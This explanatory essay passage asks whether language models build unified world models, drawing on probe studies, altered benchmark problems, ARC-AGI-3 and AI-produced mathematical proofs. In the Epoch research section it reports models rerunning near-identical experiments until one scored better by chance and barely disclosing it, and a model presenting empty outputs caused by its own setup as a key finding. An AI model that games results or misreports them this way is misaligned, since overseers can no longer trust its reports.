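A network that uses the proposed states should *respect* them by giving two inputs in the same state the same prediction. It should also *distinguish* them, so that over many random labellings its predictions for two inputs in different states agree only half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

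One of their test cases was a street like the one above, but with five junctions and the option of standing still. A transformer always preferred a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, which has to carry a summary of the past from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks they tested were more likely to confuse junctions with the same legal moves, such as B and C. The taxi network also gave such junctions similar directions but could still tell them apart, so this tendency doesn't rule out a good map.

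### From orbits to forces

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also answers other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

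The probe showed little sign of Newton's law. After fine-tuning on small tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the network often made different predictions for nearly identical states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself, giving it the true values at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

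They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance at all. The formula-searching program found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple method that received the true states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules and applied a different law to each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws, because the program always returns a formula and may return a different one for each sample if the predictions are poor.

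*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, traces much of the failure to how the network received its data. The transformer read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the published network and found that even its representation of position was rough, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on them. In a simpler task with the same number of symbols, widening the network's input vectors from 32 to 768 numbers helped little, but cutting the number of symbols to 128 helped a great deal.

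They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With the last 100, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

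This weakens the claim that the original network had only piecemeal rules. A network that represented the ellipse once and used it for every orbit would have learned a real regularity, but it would still fail a test for Newton's law. The inductive bias probe can show that a network lacks the world model the examiner proposed, but the network may have another. However, Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They also gave every system the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and their networks never had to learn how the force varies with mass.

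### Does fine-tuning show what was already there?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the result depends on both the network's existing organisation and how the examiner trains it. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello test, a transformer fine-tuned on 10 examples scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 for respecting states and 0.85 for distinguishing them. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as an untrained copy that learns the same tasks.

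That comparison gave a puzzling result for Othello. With 100 examples, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at respecting board states (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at distinguishing them (0.62 against 0.84). But training on the game clearly helped with more natural questions about the board. The trained transformer was 95.6% accurate at predicting whether there were more black or white discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

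The random labels may explain the difference. A network that represents the board square by square should extend a label learned for one board to others that differ by only a disc or two. This sensible generalisation lowers its score for distinguishing states, because the test treats all boards as unrelated. Questions that depend on the discs are a fairer test of whether a network can reuse its representation of the board. Networks in the study with better probe scores did tend to do better on such questions, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

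Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by putting the examples in the prompt. Vafa and colleagues did this in a small experiment with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's full path and the strength of the force at 10 of its 450 points, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law of gravitation. All three models could have stated that law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Repeating the experiment with the numbers labelled as forces would show whether the models could use the law when they didn't have to work out that it was relevant.

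## Altered problems, inconsistent answers and new discoveries

Changing one detail of a question is one of the easiest ways to test a model. If the model solves the original problem but not the altered one, its success may have depended on something that should not have mattered.

### Adding in base nine

Some alterations, such as new names in a word problem, should make no difference to the method. Others change an assumption, so the right answer changes too, in a way the examiner can work out. Either way, the examiner measures the fall in accuracy, often as a share of the original score:

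relative drop = (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / original accuracy

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when its total reaches nine. So 27 + 62 = 100, because 7 + 2 is nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again. The machine that adds by columns would need new facts for 36 of the 81 pairs of digits but could keep its procedure, while the machine with the table would need a new table. With its old table, it would still get about 31% of two-digit sums right, because the two bases give the same digits whenever neither column adds up to more than eight. A modest score on altered problems may therefore only mean that a model gave the answers to the original ones.

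Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 such sums in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), along with ten other altered tasks, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine. The researchers also asked for the next number after a given one (in base nine, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 could usually answer, so misunderstanding the instruction does not alone explain its errors. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. A single rule with an adjustable base would work equally well in all of them, so the difference looks like an effect of how well the training text covers each base.

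A drop in accuracy on altered problems doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule, though. Llama often computed the right sum for a calendar question and then failed to turn it into a month. GPT-4 may similarly have failed in base nine because it added correctly in base ten but got the conversion wrong.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of the set. Changing the numbers hurt models more than changing the names. Some of the variation between versions means nothing, since a model with a 95% chance on each of 100 problems will typically vary by about two points from one set to the next. The larger effect came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, of which five are rather small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. OpenAI's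 o1-preview lost about 17 percentage points on problems with such remarks, and one small model lost more than 60. (The remark isn't quite innocent. Textbook problems seldom contain idle information, so a pupil might also suspect that the small kiwis don't count.)

Neither test is hard enough to tell us much about current models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models are still uneven but no longer make simple errors, so the unevenness is harder to describe. The lack of simple errors also makes altered problems harder to write, because the examiner has to find a change that matters at the limit of the model's ability. People have also discussed the 2024 examples so widely that training data may now cover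 base-nine sums well.

### Ten versions of one instruction

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether models follow instructions consistently when a prompt is varied. They started from 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and used a language model to write nine variants of each. Three variants reworded the prompt, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed the requirement or the task around it, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit for a prompt only if it satisfied the original and all nine variants.

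GPT-5 was the most consistent of the 46 models tested. It satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts, but it satisfied all ten versions of a prompt in 78.4% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%. Alibaba's tiny Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

It would be easy to read the 18.3% as the damage done by small changes of wording, but most of the variants changed more than the wording. With rewordings alone, GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three variants for 90.4% of prompts. More importantly, passing ten tests is harder than passing one for any system that sometimes fails. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on every version, it would pass all ten only

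0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of the time. It did better than this because its failures clustered on the same prompts. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was any less accurate on the variants than on the originals. It shows that GPT-5's errors are scattered enough to matter to someone who needs it to be right every time.

Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions of each prompt, so consistency is partly separate from accuracy. In a pilot experiment, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts, even though any reply that met the first limit would also have met the second. A model with one dependable procedure for controlling length should not have had this trouble.

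Dong and colleagues got their best improvement by generating several replies and rejecting those that failed a check, which left the network itself unchanged. With this method, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters became more reliable than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the most consistent open model without the check. Reliable outputs can therefore come from a checker outside the network, which will matter for the mathematical proofs below.

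### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that language models often can't recognise examples of simple concepts they can explain, whereas most people can. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked about the poem afterwards, it recognised that the word was wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues named the pattern after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

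They begin with the question of why exams work for people. An exam asks only a few questions, but people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and well-chosen questions can expose all of them. Let F be the set of ways in which people interpret the concept, and f* the correct interpretation. The questions S are "keystone" questions if

any f in F that agrees with f* on every question in S is f* itself

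A model's interpretation may lie outside F. The model can then answer every keystone question correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere that no person would make.

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often models misapplied a concept they had defined correctly. This potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both generating and editing them. The classification figure uses a scale on which guessing scores 1, so it corresponds to wrong answers on about 27% of yes-or-no questions. In another test, models produced examples of a concept and later judged whether their own examples were correct. This test needs no answer key, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least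 once.

If a model used the same representation of rhyme to explain it and to write verse, the two abilities should tend to succeed and fail together. The results are therefore roughly what we would expect from fracture, and they resemble the cases where models could recall a fact in only one direction.

But there are other explanations. Plenty of people can define a sonnet but not write one, so the argument needs evidence that people who give correct definitions do well on these same tasks. A model also receives text as tokens, with no direct information about sound, so it could have a unified concept of rhyme and still choose a bad word because it has the pronunciation wrong. The models are also old by now. These objections weaken the paper's claim about benchmarks less than any claim about representations, because definitions are among the easiest things to memorize and giving one is very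 weak evidence of understanding.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

Failures of this sort can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the controls, rules and aim by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

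GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with such an adapter. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, which is arguably fair if products like ChatGPT do the same. OpenAI's chart was less fair because it compared this score with those of older models tested without an adapter.

The same model scored 70.3% with one software setup and 100% with another that suited it better. The lower score is therefore little evidence of how the network organises what it knows, although someone who had seen only that score might have blamed a poor internal model of the games.

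The rise from under 1% is harder to interpret. It shows that the March scores didn't prove language models can't learn an unfamiliar world. We can't infer from it that the newer networks are better organised, because OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Once a test's format is public, a developer can also generate thousands of similar games for practice, which would raise coverage. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned against taking it as proof of general intelligence.

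### Proofs at the edge of mathematics

A harder test of the fracture hypothesis is how models perform on problems their training data doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to persist at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce, and Sheppard and colleagues repeat their suggestion that it harms creativity as well as generalisation. If so, models should be poor at discovering anything new.

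On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reports that it used ideas from a distant area. Human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks. Structured understanding can be reused wherever it applies. Applying an idea far from where it usually appears is close to that kind of reuse, and should be difficult for a model that has only a patchwork of narrow rules.

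On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable can take one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable, following the constraints, and trying another value if they clash. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that once a few constraints may fail, it is NP-hard, for large enough k, to tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from those in which almost none can. This implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard.

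In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Proofs in this area need a code, a redundant way of writing a value so that a few random checks will expose a false one. Researchers had mostly tried a handful of known codes. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the long code or the short code. She still suspects that a more natural code would also work.

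Other results in the release contradicted expectations or departed from the usual methods. The new algorithm for multiplying n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37, and uses a completely different approach. OpenAI's models also showed that a suitable oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, makes it possible to perform every quantum operation efficiently. Aaronson and most of his colleagues had expected the opposite since he and Greg Kuperberg posed the problem.

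November brought two more. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the cost of computing two similar quantities. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n × n matrix takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with n. For the permanent, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, the proofs give minimum numbers of roughly

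exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) (Anthropic)

exp(c (log n)^(5/4)) (OpenAI)

for some constant c in each case. Both grow faster than any polynomial. Two companies' systems solving the same famous problem makes it hard to dismiss the result as one lucky run.

These proofs refute the broad prediction that models will do badly on any problem nobody has solved. They are consistent with a narrower prediction, that models will do badly on topics with little data, because a famous open problem has decades of papers recording partial results, failed attempts and techniques. Complexity theorists have written a great deal about unique games, and people were still making progress in the area. As the rumour of an AI proof spread, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

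We also mostly see the successes. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in the summer, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Without a list of those problems, outsiders can't tell whether the failures have something in common, such as a lack of existing literature.

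Moshkovitz harshly criticized the writing in the Unique Games paper. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and she had to ask the model Astra to gather the main claims of one step from across the text. But disorganized writing is only weak evidence that the network behind it is disorganized. Human mathematicians also write bad first drafts of good ideas, and a model's training may reward it for reaching a correct proof but hardly at all for explaining it.

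### Research without new ideas

Models have a poorer record outside mathematics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI built to see whether models can invent a machine learning method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a real training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a paper the models had not seen. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

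Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human paper's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. Correcting for this and for results outside the rules reduced the figure to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and they mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all.

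Newer models were probably trained on the paper, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the paper's technique without naming it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the technique but stopped after several bad experiments. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, since these models apparently had the idea available and couldn't make it work. This was a single research problem, and another might have turned out differently.

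Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for employees. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on those that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. Astra can surely state that a faulty instrument gives faulty readings, but it failed to apply this principle to an instrument it had set up itself, much like the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not use it.

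The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models and found that none met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ greatly in what they can do with their abilities.

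Even in mathematics, some records owe more to effort than to invention. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

and its rank says how many independent starting points are needed to generate all the solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record stood at 29 from 2024 until August 2026, when Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude needed only days to beat a record that had taken people years. The record is now 32.

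Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* explains how the search worked. By one participant's estimate, the searchers have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves, and only three have a rank of at least 32. All the record curves come from a 2006 technique of Elkies's, which slices a certain surface to produce promising candidates. His surface was the only useful one for years, but since August, Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist at the centre of the AI search, has found several more. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the mathematician Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or machine has the idea needed to settle the question. So a human idea made the search feasible, and computers did most of the searching, with AI's help. Alpöge's role in both results is a reason for caution, since Anthropic's models can evidently contribute to a brute-force search in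 one project and a deep proof in another.

### Search with a checker

Perhaps the proofs, too, came mostly from search. Suppose a model has a chance p of producing a correct proof at each attempt, and a program such as Lean can recognise one. After N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The public would see one correct proof but not the 2,999 or so failures. Understanding the subject better would raise the chance of success per attempt, but the announcement shows only that the company made enough attempts to find a proof.

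Blind search is impractical for a long proof. If a proof needs 20 right choices and the model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time, it needs about 10²⁰ attempts on average to get them all right. If each choice could be checked before the next, the model would need only about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Lean can do part of this checking, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but it can't confirm that the result is useful. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, depends on choosing the right code long before anyone can tell that it will work.

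Good choices of that kind require something that narrows the search enormously. This could be a well-organised understanding of the subject, or thousands of overlapping rules of thumb about which constructions tend to help, like the local rules in Othello-GPT but far more refined. A correct proof of a new theorem is excellent evidence of capability, and it counts against the idea that models can only combine fragments very close to their training data. It is much weaker evidence that each concept in the proof has a single representation inside the network, because either explanation would produce valid proofs.

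The search account explains the contrast with Epoch's results rather well. A proof checker is exact and takes little compute compared with training a model. An experiment in machine learning takes hours of GPU time and returns a noisy number, which is why Fable 5 and Sol could improve their scores by repeating themselves. No program can recognise an important finding. Models seem to be strong where a quick, reliable check exists and weaker where they need judgment. But training could produce the same pattern without search, since companies can give models a great deal of practice on problems whose answers a program can mark.

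Outsiders can't separate these explanations without knowing how many attempts each proof took, how many problems the model failed on, and whether p rises after a success. If a model has acquired a new concept during a proof, related theorems that use the concept should become much easier for it to prove.

### People and learning efficiency

Comparisons with people make all these tests easier to interpret. People who add well in base ten are slow and error-prone in base nine because the sums they have memorised interfere, but we don't conclude that they don't understand carrying. A model's drop in performance on altered problems is therefore informative mainly when it is larger than the drop for people given plenty of time and paper. The same applies to Dong and colleagues' ten versions, since few office workers would meet every length limit in ten similar requests without counting.

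A more basic difference is how much experience a learner needs. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times that figure. Since a learner with structured understanding should need fewer examples, the gap suggests that models trained by gradient descent have to learn many things again and again.

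The comparison is uneven, however, because children also see, touch and experiment, and they start with brains shaped by evolution. Llama's training text also covers law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, a range no child learns. And an inefficient learner may still reach a well-organised solution. The networks that found the rotation method for addition, for example, took thousands of passes through the data to do so.

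Comparing a trained model with an adult is fairer when both meet something new. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this because it counts the actions taken in unfamiliar games. By that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra with its adapter learns about as efficiently as the people whose results set the standard. But the model has had far more practice than they have, possibly including practice on similar games. Ma and Anand used hundreds of examples to teach Qwen3 models a grid language. Because the language was new to the models, it would allow a stricter comparison, but people have not taken the same test.
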